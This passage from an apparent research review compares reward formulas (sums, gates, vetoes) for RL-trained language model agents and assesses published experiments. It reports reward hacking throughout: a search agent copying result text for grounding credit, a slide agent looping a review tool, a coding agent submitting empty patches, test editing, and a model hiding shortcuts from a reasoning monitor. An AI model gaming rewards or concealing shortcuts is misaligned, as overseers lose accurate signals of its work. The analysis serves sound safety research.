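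In the second study, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each conversation's own detailed rubric, and appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. With a weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of that loss, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none.

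Grouping works by changing how much each criterion adds to the reward. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria. If the reward is their sum, meeting one always adds a quarter of the full reward. If all four must hold, meeting one adds, on average, the full reward times the probability that the other three also hold. Assuming the criteria are independent, that is 13% of the full reward if each holds half the time and 73% if each holds 90% of the time. A policy therefore gains little from meeting easy criteria in a group it usually fails, and a lot from completing a group it has nearly finished.

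The researchers checked this before training by editing 300 of the untrained model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Their full method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
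| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Grouping removed the reward for naming things, but it didn't increase the penalty for leaving out the key recommendation. Both score changes from that omission are smaller than the one-point shift caused by simple rewording. One plausible reason is that most groups had already failed on some other criterion, so they had no credit left to lose when the recommendation was removed.

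ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.8 for appropriateness with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum. The smaller model still gave much less appropriate advice than before training. Having the judge grade the whole list at once, much like Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation, recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, slightly more than grouping did. So the harm seems to come from giving a fixed reward for each criterion, and strict grouping is only one way to avoid this.

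ProRubric still adds its group scores together, so a high score in one group can make up for failure in another. An agent writing the pension report could skip the employment question and still earn the reward for well-sourced reform dates. A gate that withholds all reward unless a report meets every essential criterion would prevent this, but if the agent rarely met them all, most of its reports would earn nothing.

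## Experiments on search, tool-use and software agents

An agent working on the pension question may take forty actions before it writes a sentence. Many of them must be right for the result to pass a check, so success is rarer than in single-answer tasks. Many developers therefore add rewards for intermediate behaviour, such as valid tool calls or varied searches. These small rewards add up over a long run. At 0.01 per successful call, 35 calls add 0.35 to the total reward, which may be more than the agent could gain by improving the report.

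Learned scores can also differ in what the judge is given. If it is given only the finished report, it can't check whether the agent opened the pages cited. Showing it the agent's actions makes this check possible, but it may then also reward searches that look diligent and contribute nothing.

### A search agent that gained reward and lost accuracy

The five-term search reward described earlier comes from Verma's (2026) book, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The first version of the reward added the five terms together.

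At step 500, the agent's exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%. By step 1000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, while accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1416.

None of the five reward terms was learned, so the policy exploited rules. Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but the timeline for step 1000 shows about one query per question and a grounding score of about 88%. Those figures fit a different exploit, in which the agent searches once and copies words from the results to collect the grounding reward while avoiding the penalties for extra and repeated queries.

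Verma then put the four behaviour terms behind the soft gate described earlier, and reports that the hacking stopped. In a later ablation that kept the other improvements, training with a plain sum and no gate didn't collapse either, though the agent did worse than with the gated reward. The gate therefore seems to have improved the agent but not to have been the only thing that prevented collapse, and Verma reads the ablation the same way. Removing the behaviour terms altogether was worse than leaving them ungated. An agent trained on F1 alone flooded the search tool with queries, and Verma stopped that run at about step 600.

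Exact match on held-out questions is a sound measure of true quality here, because it includes none of the behaviour terms. The size of the differences is less certain, because early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset. When Verma retested one checkpoint on 500 questions, its accuracy on one dataset fell from 66.7% to 55.6%.

Large penalties can also make the soft gate rank answers wrongly. The gate is 0.73 for a completely right answer, so if the behaviour terms add up to less than −1.37, that answer earns less than a completely wrong one. A developer who gates penalties this way has to cap the total penalty.

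### Citations that count only when the answer is right

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) applied a learned score only to answers that passed a correctness check. They trained search agents on artificial questions that require several linked facts. To answer a question such as where the architect of a country's tallest bridge was born, the agent has to identify the bridge, then the architect and then the birthplace.

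Before training, a language model splits each question into single statements with placeholders for the unknown names, and these statements become the rubric. A judge then checks the agent's final response in three steps:

1. The response has to name every unknown in the statement. An agent that gives the birthplace without naming the architect gets no credit for the statements that involve the architect.
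2. The web text the agent retrieved from its cited pages has to support the statement. The system reads at most 20 cited links, so that the agent can't gain by citing everything it found.
3. The statement has to connect to the final answer through other supported statements. This rules out credit for true facts about an unrelated bridge.

The rubric score *s* is the share of statements that pass all three steps. With *c* for a correct answer, the reward is

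$$R = (1-\alpha)\,c + \alpha\,c\,\hat{s}, \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

where *ŝ* is the agent's rubric score divided by the highest score in its group. A correct answer earns between 0.7 and 1, and a wrong one earns nothing.

The gate is needed because the rubric doesn't test whether the answer is right. The third step starts from whatever answer the agent gave, and the names along the way don't have to match those used to build the question. A wrong answer with a complete chain of citations could therefore get a full rubric score. The formula also ensures that, before normalisation, no improvement in the rubric score can make up for losing more than 30% of the correct answers.

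Dividing by the group's best score is a concern because a correct answer that supports only one statement in five still earns the full bonus if no other answer in the group is better documented.

The table gives accuracy for the 30-billion-parameter model, with unweighted averages over four benchmarks. All reinforcement learning used runs of up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers tested each agent at that limit and at twice that length.

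| Training | BrowseComp, 64k | BrowseComp, 128k | Average, 64k | Average, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 20.5% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| Correct answer only | 16.0% | 18.9% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| Partial credit for wrong answers | 13.1% | 18.5% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| Correct answer plus gated rubric | 17.9% | 24.8% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

With the longer limit, the agent rewarded only for correct answers did slightly worse than it had before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that such agents learn shortcuts, such as answering from one or two of the clues and ignoring the rest. If so, the agent was exploiting a check that covered only the final answer, and the learned score fixed this by making the agent account for every clue.

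The partial-credit run is the closest thing to an ungated control in this comparison. It gives wrong answers credit for finding some of the right names along the way, which is a different score from the rubric. No run adds the rubric score to wrong answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the gate. The accuracy figures don't depend on the rubric, since better citations don't make a wrong answer right. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged both the answers and the rubrics during training, so a policy that got it to accept a wrong answer would also receive the rubric bonus.

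In the pension report, the method would suit the list of reforms and their dates, but the employment question has no chain of hidden names to check with a rubric.

### Pointing at evidence in images

*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to questions about images and videos. In its system, Argos, the model gives the coordinates of objects it mentions as evidence. A detection model and a segmentation model check whether each point lands on the named object. A larger model scores how well the reasoning supports the answer.

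With *a* for accuracy, *v* for the share of points that land correctly and *q* for reasoning quality, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a < \tau \\ \dfrac{a + v + 0.1\,q}{2.1} & \text{if } a \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

The threshold τ is 1, so the learned scores count only for fully correct answers. A correct answer with no valid evidence earns 0.48. If the threshold were lower, an answer that improved enough to cross it without valid evidence would lose reward, a problem the gated length penalty also had.

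In a small ablation with about 1,500 training examples, the full reward averaged 53.3% over eight benchmarks. Removing the reasoning score lowered the average to 52.5%, and also removing the visual evidence score lowered it to 52.3%. On one of the eight benchmarks, the accuracy reward alone did best. The benchmarks are separate from the training reward, but a one-point gain in one small experiment is weak evidence. The ablation also keeps the gate throughout, so it doesn't compare gating the reward terms with summing them.

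Tan and colleagues also found that training on accuracy alone made the model's pointing much less accurate. Because the model chooses which objects to mention, it could exploit their score by pointing at large, easy objects that have little to do with the question, which would raise its average.

### Small weights and a late start

Agent training can also limit a learned score without a gate. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a plain weighted sum with very small weights to train search agents to use the documents they retrieve in their reasoning. An existing agent, Search-R1, did this in only about 56% of cases on one set of multi-step questions.

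VERITAS adds two terms to a reward of 1 for an exact match. A reward model scores whether the agent's reasoning after each search draws on the retrieved text, with a weight of 0.05. A string match tests whether the final answer appears in the preceding reasoning, with a weight of 0.02. Together they add at most 0.07, so a wrong answer can't score higher than a right one. Training used PPO, so the small weights don't cancel out as they can under GRPO's reward normalization.

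The timing of the reward model still mattered. In one comparison using only the exact match and the reward model, the researchers either applied the reward model from the first step or left it out for the first pass through the data and then phased it in over half a pass.

| Training | Exact match | Reasoning uses retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Reward model from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
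| Reward model phased in later | 44.7% | 69.7% |

Xu and colleagues describe the early start as reward hacking, because the agent traded accuracy for faithfulness. By these figures, though, accuracy failed to improve but didn't fall below that of the run without the reward model. Weights above 0.05 also hurt accuracy. Delaying the reward model, like DeepSeek's late use of preference rewards, limits how long the policy can optimise the learned score.

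Exact match measures correctness independently of the reward model, but the faithfulness figures are less independent than they seem. The researchers used a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to assess existing agents, but they describe using their reward model for both training and the later evaluation. A policy that had learned to score well on the reward model would therefore appear more faithful, even if it were not. The reward model's judgments matched one researcher's labels 91% of the time on 100 examples, but those examples came from agents that had not trained against it. The study has no gated version for comparison.

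Giving Search-R1 a rule-based reward for correct formatting raised its accuracy slightly, from 43.1% to 43.6%, but reduced the share of reasoning that used the retrieved text from 60.8% to 36.3%, a decline that measuring accuracy alone would have missed. The agent often went from one set of results to the next query without discussing what it had found.

### A slide-making agent that stopped making slides

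Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to research a topic and build a slide deck with 14 tools. Their quality score *Q* is a weighted average of six terms. Language models supply half of the total weight, by grading the design of the slides and by trying to guess the original brief from the finished deck. Rules and word matches supply most of the rest. The reward for each action is

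$$r = (Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}) + r_{\text{action}}$$

where the last term is 0.01 for a successful action and −0.02 for a failed one.

After 200 training steps, the agent completed 95.8% of its decks. After 300 it completed none, and by step 1000 it called the deck-review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. That tool reported success even when the deck was empty, so the agent earned 0.01 per call, or 0.35 in total. The average training reward kept rising throughout the collapse.

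Completing the deck could have brought more reward over a whole run than the loop did. Changes in *Q* add up to the final quality, so a complete deck of the quality reached at step 200 would have received a total reward of at least 0.72. But the review tool was safe, while productive tools sometimes failed. The researchers used groups of only two outputs, for which GRPO gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between them. Suppose a productive action works with probability *p*, and that it beats the review tool when it works and loses when it fails. Its average advantage against the review tool is then 2*p* − 1, so training discourages it if it works less than half the time, however much it would improve the deck.

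In this case, the policy exploited the rule-based bonus, not the judges. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam also blame the tiny groups and the lack of a KL penalty, but they did not change these one at a time. They also did not run a gated version. A rule that gave the bonus only for completed decks would not have rewarded this loop.

The collapse is beyond doubt, because anyone can verify it by counting the slides. The earlier gain is harder to assess. Average quality rose from 0.544 to 0.724, but the researchers measured it with the same formula and judge that they used in training. The rise in completion from 70.8% to 95.8% is stronger evidence of improvement.

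### A veto on damage to student records

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Change*, trained a tutoring agent that keeps files, practice records and a profile for each student. An agent with this access can write a good lesson and still damage the student's records. In one case, the untrained model saved a clear handout on conditional probability and then logged a learning event, which automatically updated the student's profile even though the student had not submitted any work.

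The reward combines three scores between 0 and 1. *T* is the share of requested effects that the agent achieved, such as saving a file in the right place. *P* is the share of ordering rules that it followed, such as reading the source material before writing. A program computes both from snapshots taken around every tool call. *J* is a judge's score for the quality of the saved work. With *C* = 1 for a critical violation,

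$$R = (1 - C)\,(0.35\,T + 0.35\,P + 0.30\,J)$$

Critical violations include changing a protected file, recording the same attempt twice and raising a student's mastery level without evidence. The agent gets zero even if it later undoes the change, because the snapshots record it.

The reward is a weighted sum with a veto, and it doesn't require success. An agent that follows every ordering rule and writes well but achieves none of the requested effects could earn 0.65, whereas it would earn nothing under a gate on success. The veto stops the judge from giving credit to a run that damages the records, much as gating the judge would have closed SMITH's gradient leak. Among runs without a violation, the judge's score can still make up for missing effects.

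Qwen3.8-27B was trained on 1,000 tasks and tested on 60 others, with three attempts at each. The number of attempts that passed every requirement rose from 92 to 145 out of 180. Attempts with unwanted side effects fell from 84 to 18, and those that failed a required check on the records fell from 63 to 1. The share that passed the judge's content test stayed at 93.9%.

The policy showed little sign of exploiting the judge. In periodic tests, average judged quality fell from 98.0 to 94.7 out of 100 while the success rate rose. But the scores were already close to the maximum, so the policy had little to gain from raising them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the veto would perform with a judge whose scores had room to rise.

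Results also differed by task. The agent improved from 13 passes out of 30 to all 30 on explanations, where it mostly had to leave the records alone. It stayed at 12 out of 30 on diagnostic feedback, where it had to decide which records to change. Wang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO, which gives every action in a run the same advantage, making it hard for the agent to learn to inspect a record before editing it.

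The veto may also contribute. Suppose one of a task's four required effects is a risky edit. Skipping the edit lowers *T* to 0.75 and the reward to 0.91, if the other scores are perfect. Attempting it gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it causes a violation. Skipping it therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of a violation exceeds about 9%. The agent's results on profile updates and scheduling fell from six passes out of six to four, which fits this explanation, though the samples are tiny.

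Wang and colleagues tested the agent on separately written tasks that three people had reviewed, and used a program to inspect the resulting records. This makes the gain in record-keeping credible, although the tests and the training reward define a violation the same way. The study did not include a run without the veto or ablate the individual terms.

### Software agents and gates that never open

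Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, did run an ungated control. They trained an agent to fix issues in software projects. The outcome reward is a ladder with four rungs:

| Result of the run | Outcome reward |
|---|---|
| The agent never submits | −2 |
| It submits without changing the code | −1 |
| It submits a patch that fails the tests | 0 |
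| It submits a patch that passes | 10 |

Each step can also earn rewards for correct format (0.1) and tool use. The proposed method, G-RA, adds these step rewards only if the outcome reward passes a threshold, while the control, D-RA, always adds them. Every reward term is rule-based. The next table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training | Submitted | Changed the code | Solved the issue |
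|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Step rewards always added, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Step rewards gated, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Step rewards gated, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

Without the gate, the agent almost stopped submitting. Submitting ends the run, after which the agent gets no more step rewards. Ten more correctly formatted steps add as much reward as submitting an empty patch instead of nothing, so the agent can get more reward by continuing than by submitting.

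The gate prevented this, but the agent did not get better at fixing software. Judged by hidden tests, an independent measure of quality, it solved 0.2% of the issues both before and after training, and none on a second benchmark. The rise in submissions came mostly from empty ones. Empty submissions went from 28% of runs to 71% by step 75, assuming the share that changed the code is a share of submitted work only. The ladder rewards this because an empty submission earns one point more than no submission.

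Sun and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of the threshold. In their formula, an outcome reward of 0 closes the gate, so step rewards would count only for patches that pass. But elsewhere they write that step rewards disappear when the patch is missing or empty, which would open the gate for failing patches too. If the training tasks were as hard as the test tasks, only 1.6% of groups of eight runs would contain a solution, so if the formula is right, the gate almost never opened. In that case, the agent in the gated run learned from little except the ladder, and the experiment mainly shows that the agent did better without the step rewards.

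Verma warns that a correctness gate stops reward hacking only if the agent answers correctly often enough to pass it. Otherwise the reward is nearly always zero. The soft gate has the same problem because it multiplies the behaviour terms by only 0.05 when F1 is 0.1. Verma suggests first training the agent on examples of successful runs, giving partial credit for accuracy, or starting with easier tasks.

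The tutoring veto avoids the problem because it blocks the reward only when the agent does something wrong. The average reward was already 0.557 over the first 20 updates. A success gate instead blocks the reward unless the agent completes the task. When success is rare, a veto therefore leaves much more reward to train on, though it also lets through more of the judge's mistakes.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, tested an all-or-nothing reward on a related task, in which a model writes a complete interactive web application in one response and a language model checks it against a rubric. They started each run from the same model, which passed 26.85% of MiniAppBench, a benchmark of such applications. Training with a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise raised this only to 27.00%.

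A banded reward did better. With *P* for the total penalty for unmet criteria, it was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the format or code is invalid} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the application would not run} \\ 0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - P) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model then passed 33.00%. The experiment changed partial credit and the bands at the same time, so it can't separate their effects, and it has no plain weighted sum as a control. The system also inferred from the source code whether an application would run, so even the lower bands depended partly on a model's judgment.

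Telling the model where it had failed helped more than changing the formula. The researchers traced each unmet criterion to the code that probably caused it and gave that code up to three times the usual weight when a response scored below its group's average. This raised the pass rate to 41.25%. The pass rate was only 37.00% when they also penalised the faulty code in responses that scored above average. The gain supports Wang and colleagues' argument that a single advantage is too crude for a long output. A tutoring agent that edits a record too early might learn more from a penalty on that action than from a score of zero for the whole run.

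Jin and colleagues tested their model on benchmarks that weren't part of the training reward. Their full method also raised the score on a second such benchmark, ArtifactsBench, from 71.71 to 76.19. The model therefore probably didn't just learn to satisfy the training judge, though these results don't show how often that judge gave false credit.

### A proposal for office work

Office tasks such as reconciling spreadsheets often have no ready-made check. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes building one for each task. Language models use the request and a few initial attempts to write pass-or-fail tests for what has to be correct and graded rubrics for quality. For example, if a weekly report gives a completion rate, a test recalculates it from the source rows.

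The system then tests its own reward for failures. It creates outputs that should pass, outputs with deliberate errors, and near misses, and has other models label them without seeing the reward. It accepts a repair to the reward only if the repair fixes a failure and the reward still correctly judges every case it got right before. The reward then stays fixed while the agent revises its work.

The researchers used this reward to revise and select outputs. A new version replaces the output the agent produced without the reward only if a panel of models ranks it higher and it passes every test that output passes. The share of tasks the agent completed successfully in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on one benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on another. These results come from the benchmarks' own graders, which are independent of the constructed reward. The method uses many more model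 calls than a single attempt, and the study doesn't compare it with other ways of using those calls.

Feng and colleagues suggest the reward could also be used for reinforcement learning, but they did not test this. In comparisons of two candidate outputs, the reward avoided reversing the benchmark grader's order in 82.3% of cases on the first benchmark and 80.5% on the second. It reversed the order in the remaining cases, nearly a fifth of pairs, and training would give an agent far more chance to exploit those errors than selection does. For training, developers would also have to combine the separate verdicts into one number, either by adding them, gating them or letting some veto the rest.

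## What developers report from the systems they train

Companies that train agents for their own products use many of the combinations that researchers have tested, often at larger scale and sometimes with real users. But they usually report results for a whole training pipeline, so it is hard to tell how much the reward formula contributed.

### Gates in search products

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, uses a correctness gate. In posts from April 2026, collected in PulseAugur's *Perplexity details research on SFT+RL pipeline for accurate, efficient AI answers*, the company describes a reward that combines correctness, preference and efficiency, where preference counts only if the answer is correct. Perplexity wants to keep the model from optimising for "better-sounding wrong answers", like answer C to the pension question.

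Perplexity first fine-tunes Qwen models to follow instructions, stay within guardrails and keep to one language. It then uses reinforcement learning to improve search accuracy and make tool use more efficient. The company reports that the resulting models match or beat GPT models on factuality at a lower cost. That comparison covers the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show what the gate added.

The posts also don't specify how efficiency enters the reward. If the correctness gate applies only to the preference reward, a wrong answer can still be rewarded for being quick, and in a group of wrong answers the quickest would get the highest reward.

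Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social platform RedNote, has published the reward formula for SearchLLM, a 30-billion-parameter model that answers RedNote users' searches using posts and web pages. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward with two layers. The bottom-line layer has nine criteria, covering hallucination, basic quality, format and length. The quality layer covers qualities such as useful evidence, variety and putting the answer first.

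With *s<sub>i</sub>* for the bottom-line scores, *m* for their number and *U* for the weighted average of the quality scores, the reward is

$$R = B \cdot U, \qquad B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1 + \delta}\right)^{1/m}$$

All scores lie between 0 and 1, and δ is 0.01, which keeps *B* above zero when an answer completely fails a criterion.

Wu and colleagues call the bottom-line criteria hard constraints and write that failing one makes a response unusable, but the formula is much more lenient. Because *B* is a geometric mean of nine scores, an answer that scores 0 on one criterion and 1 on the other eight keeps 60% of its reward, and an answer with two complete failures keeps 36%. Suppose an answer about pensions contains an invented figure, fails only the criterion on false claims, and scores 0.9 for quality. It earns 0.54, more than the 0.50 earned by an answer that meets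 all nine criteria but scores 0.5 for quality. Without the ninth root, the invented figure would have cut the reward to about 0.01.

The gate also relies on judges, which a policy can fool. Rules check format and length, and a language model, DeepSeek-R1, scores the other seven bottom-line criteria. On test examples labelled by experts, the judges' accuracy was about 92–93% for two kinds of hallucination but only 78% for self-contradiction.

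To calibrate the judges, Xiaohongshu had one group of annotators score answers without seeing the judge's reasoning and another group score them with the reasoning visible. Using both groups helps catch annotators who simply trust the judge. Senior experts settled the disagreements. Running the judges took a lot of computing power, with the reward system using 16 of the 18 computing nodes in the experiments.

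### A gate tested on live users

Wu and colleagues compared their soft gate with a weighted sum of the same scores. The next table gives average scores from the reward system itself.

| Score | Before reinforcement learning | Weighted sum | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hallucination | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Basic quality | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Format and length | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
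| Use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

Wu and colleagues write that the weighted sum improved quality at the expense of the bottom line, but in the table it improved all three bottom-line scores over the starting model. It also slightly beat the gate on basic quality. The gate's largest advantage was in the use of evidence, which is part of the quality layer. The gate scored better overall, but the final scores don't show the trade-off it was supposed to prevent.

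Both runs trained on these scores, so the table can't distinguish better answers from answers that exploit the judges. In a more independent test, human experts compared answers to 1,000 queries without knowing which model had written them, and preferred SearchLLM's answers to the baselines'.

Xiaohongshu then tested SearchLLM on RedNote, giving each version of the model to 10% of users. The share of sessions in which a user stayed on the answer for more than five seconds rose by 1.03%, and the rate at which users immediately searched again fell by 2.81%, both statistically significant changes. Because these measurements come from users' behavior rather than from a judge used in training, they are unusually good evidence that SearchLLM improved in some way that users noticed.

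User metrics such as the re-search rate are weaker evidence about correctness. A user who believes a persuasive wrong answer has no reason to search again, so the rate can fall when answers become more convincing but no more accurate. Xiaohongshu also had people audit a daily sample for severe failures, such as obvious hallucinations, and reports that these stayed rare.

The live results don't isolate the gate's effect, because the baseline was the model before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues had also trained the weighted-sum model, and testing it on another tenth of users would have shown whether the formula mattered outside the laboratory.

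### Taking credit away from bad steps

A long run can succeed despite careless steps, and an outcome reward reinforces those steps along with the useful ones. The Shanghai AI Laboratory handles this in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a family of models for scientific work, by reducing the credit for individual steps after the check has decided whether the run succeeded. If run *i* has advantage *A<sub>i</sub>*, step *k* in that run gets

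$$\tilde{A}_{i,k} = \begin{cases} w_{i,k}\,A_i & \text{if } A_i > 0 \\ A_i & \text{if } A_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The process weight *w* lies between −1 and 1. A lower weight marks an error that a program can identify, such as a malformed tool call, a repeated call or running out of turns. For example, a successful run on the pension question might have an advantage of +1.73 and include one repeated search. Training ignores that search if its weight is 0, but if its weight is −1, training discourages it at full strength while still reinforcing the rest of the run.

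This design avoids two problems with adding step rewards. The weight can only lower positive credit, so an agent can't collect extra reward by making many tidy tool calls. The weight also multiplies the advantage after the comparison within the group, so normalisation can't cancel it.

Giving failed calls a weight of −1 could make an agent too cautious. Training then discourages any kind of action that fails more than half the time in successful runs, even if its rare successes solve the task. A weight of 0 doesn't have this effect.

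The weight marks only errors that a program can identify, so it is hardly a learned score. A developer could use a judge's verdict on each step in the same formula. A policy could then exploit the judge only within runs with a positive advantage.

To protect the check, the laboratory also keeps the reference solutions and hidden tests out of the agent's workspace and removes version history that might reveal the real fix. After the agent stops, the system restores the original test files before grading, so the agent gains nothing from the Countdown-Code exploit of editing a test.

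These precautions make a rising reward more believable than it would be with an unprotected check. But the evidence for the agent training is a set of selected, smoothed reward curves over 160 steps, and no run leaves out the process weights for comparison. The benchmark results don't isolate the weights' effect either, because they come from a final model that combines separately trained reasoning and agent policies.

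The laboratory did run a comparison for a related rule on answer length. When enough answers in a group have a positive advantage, the rule shifts credit from the longer ones to the shorter ones while keeping the total about the same. For example, if two correct answers each have an advantage of 1 and the longer one gets half the weight, the shorter one's advantage becomes 1.33 and the longer one's becomes 0.67. On a 35-billion-parameter model, the rule made answers much shorter and left the training reward about the same. This result is encouraging for the general approach, but it is only weak evidence of how well a judge would work for a secondary goal, because length is scored by a rule.

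### Partial credit without a gate

In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (2026), Dumitru, Rane and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks that require several tools, such as calendars, customer databases and email. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each run's tool calls and their outputs and marked each item of a rubric as passed or failed. The reward was the share of essential items passed, so a run that completed three of five essential steps earned 0.6.

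This reward has no separate correctness check. In one example, the agent had to compare the number of billing tickets in two months and find the average rate of customer feedback. It incorrectly reported a 100% fall in tickets, and it requested stock prices while looking for the feedback data. This kind of reward can still give such a run credit for the steps the agent got right.

Dumitru and colleagues tested the model on MCP Atlas, a benchmark that also grades runs against rubrics.

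| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage of the rubric | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| Tasks scoring at least 0.50 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| Tasks scoring at least 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

The post's emphasis is on pass rates, which more than doubled, but average coverage rose by only 6.9 percentage points. A threshold can make a modest improvement look large, because a task whose coverage rises from 0.45 to 0.55 adds only 0.10 to total coverage but counts as a new pass.

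Dumitru and colleagues didn't report testing whether the agent gamed the judge. They could have had a stronger panel regrade the runs, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. Without such a test, some of the gain on MCP Atlas could come from runs that only look complete to a model reading a rubric. Some changes in behaviour are easier to verify. Before training, runs often hit the step limit, but afterwards most ended with an explicit call to finish. The trained agent also made fewer repeated calls to the same tool.

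The developers argue that partial credit was necessary because a reward for complete success would have left most training batches without a signal, but they didn't train a model with that reward to test this. More than 85% of runs fell short of complete success. If 15% of runs succeeded and all tasks were equally hard, only 27% of groups of eight would contain no successful run. Their claim therefore holds only if the success rate was lower or the successes were concentrated on a few easy tasks.

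### What a penalty reads

Developers also have to decide which part of a run a judge or penalty applies to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

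If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it openly discussed fell only from about 89 to 80. So the model's wording changed far more than its behaviour. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

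A larger penalty of the same kind wouldn't have fixed this, because the model isn't penalized for a shortcut it never mentions. A gate has the same problem, since if a judge withholds reward whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the policy can keep using the shortcut and stop mentioning it.

### Controls, exploitation and interests

Repeating a large training run with a second reward formula may add little to a company's development costs. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson technical report*, on the information company's language models, puts the graphics processors for the larger model's final training run at under $450,000 and the total cost of development at about $40 million, so one more run would have added about 1%. Time may be the bigger obstacle, since the run took three weeks of a three-month schedule. But a company can also compare formulas on a smaller model, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory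 did for its length rule.

Measuring exploitation by regrading saved answers takes even less compute, because it needs no extra training. But neither Wu and colleagues nor Dumitru and colleagues report how much of the reward gained during training would be rejected by a stronger panel.

Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, measured how often released models cheated when acting as agents in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and two of Anthropic's Claude models each had a rate of 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model, but they don't show which rewards produced them, because the models also differ in their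 data, size and safeguards.

Developers who publish reports also have something to sell. Dumitru and colleagues conclude that high-quality data matters, and end by inviting readers interested in their training dataset to get in touch. Even a long report can be selective. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's 217-page safety report, thezvi complains that Google compared the new model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that the new model always came out ahead. Companies also choose which training runs to describe, and a company whose gated reward failed has little reason to publish the result.
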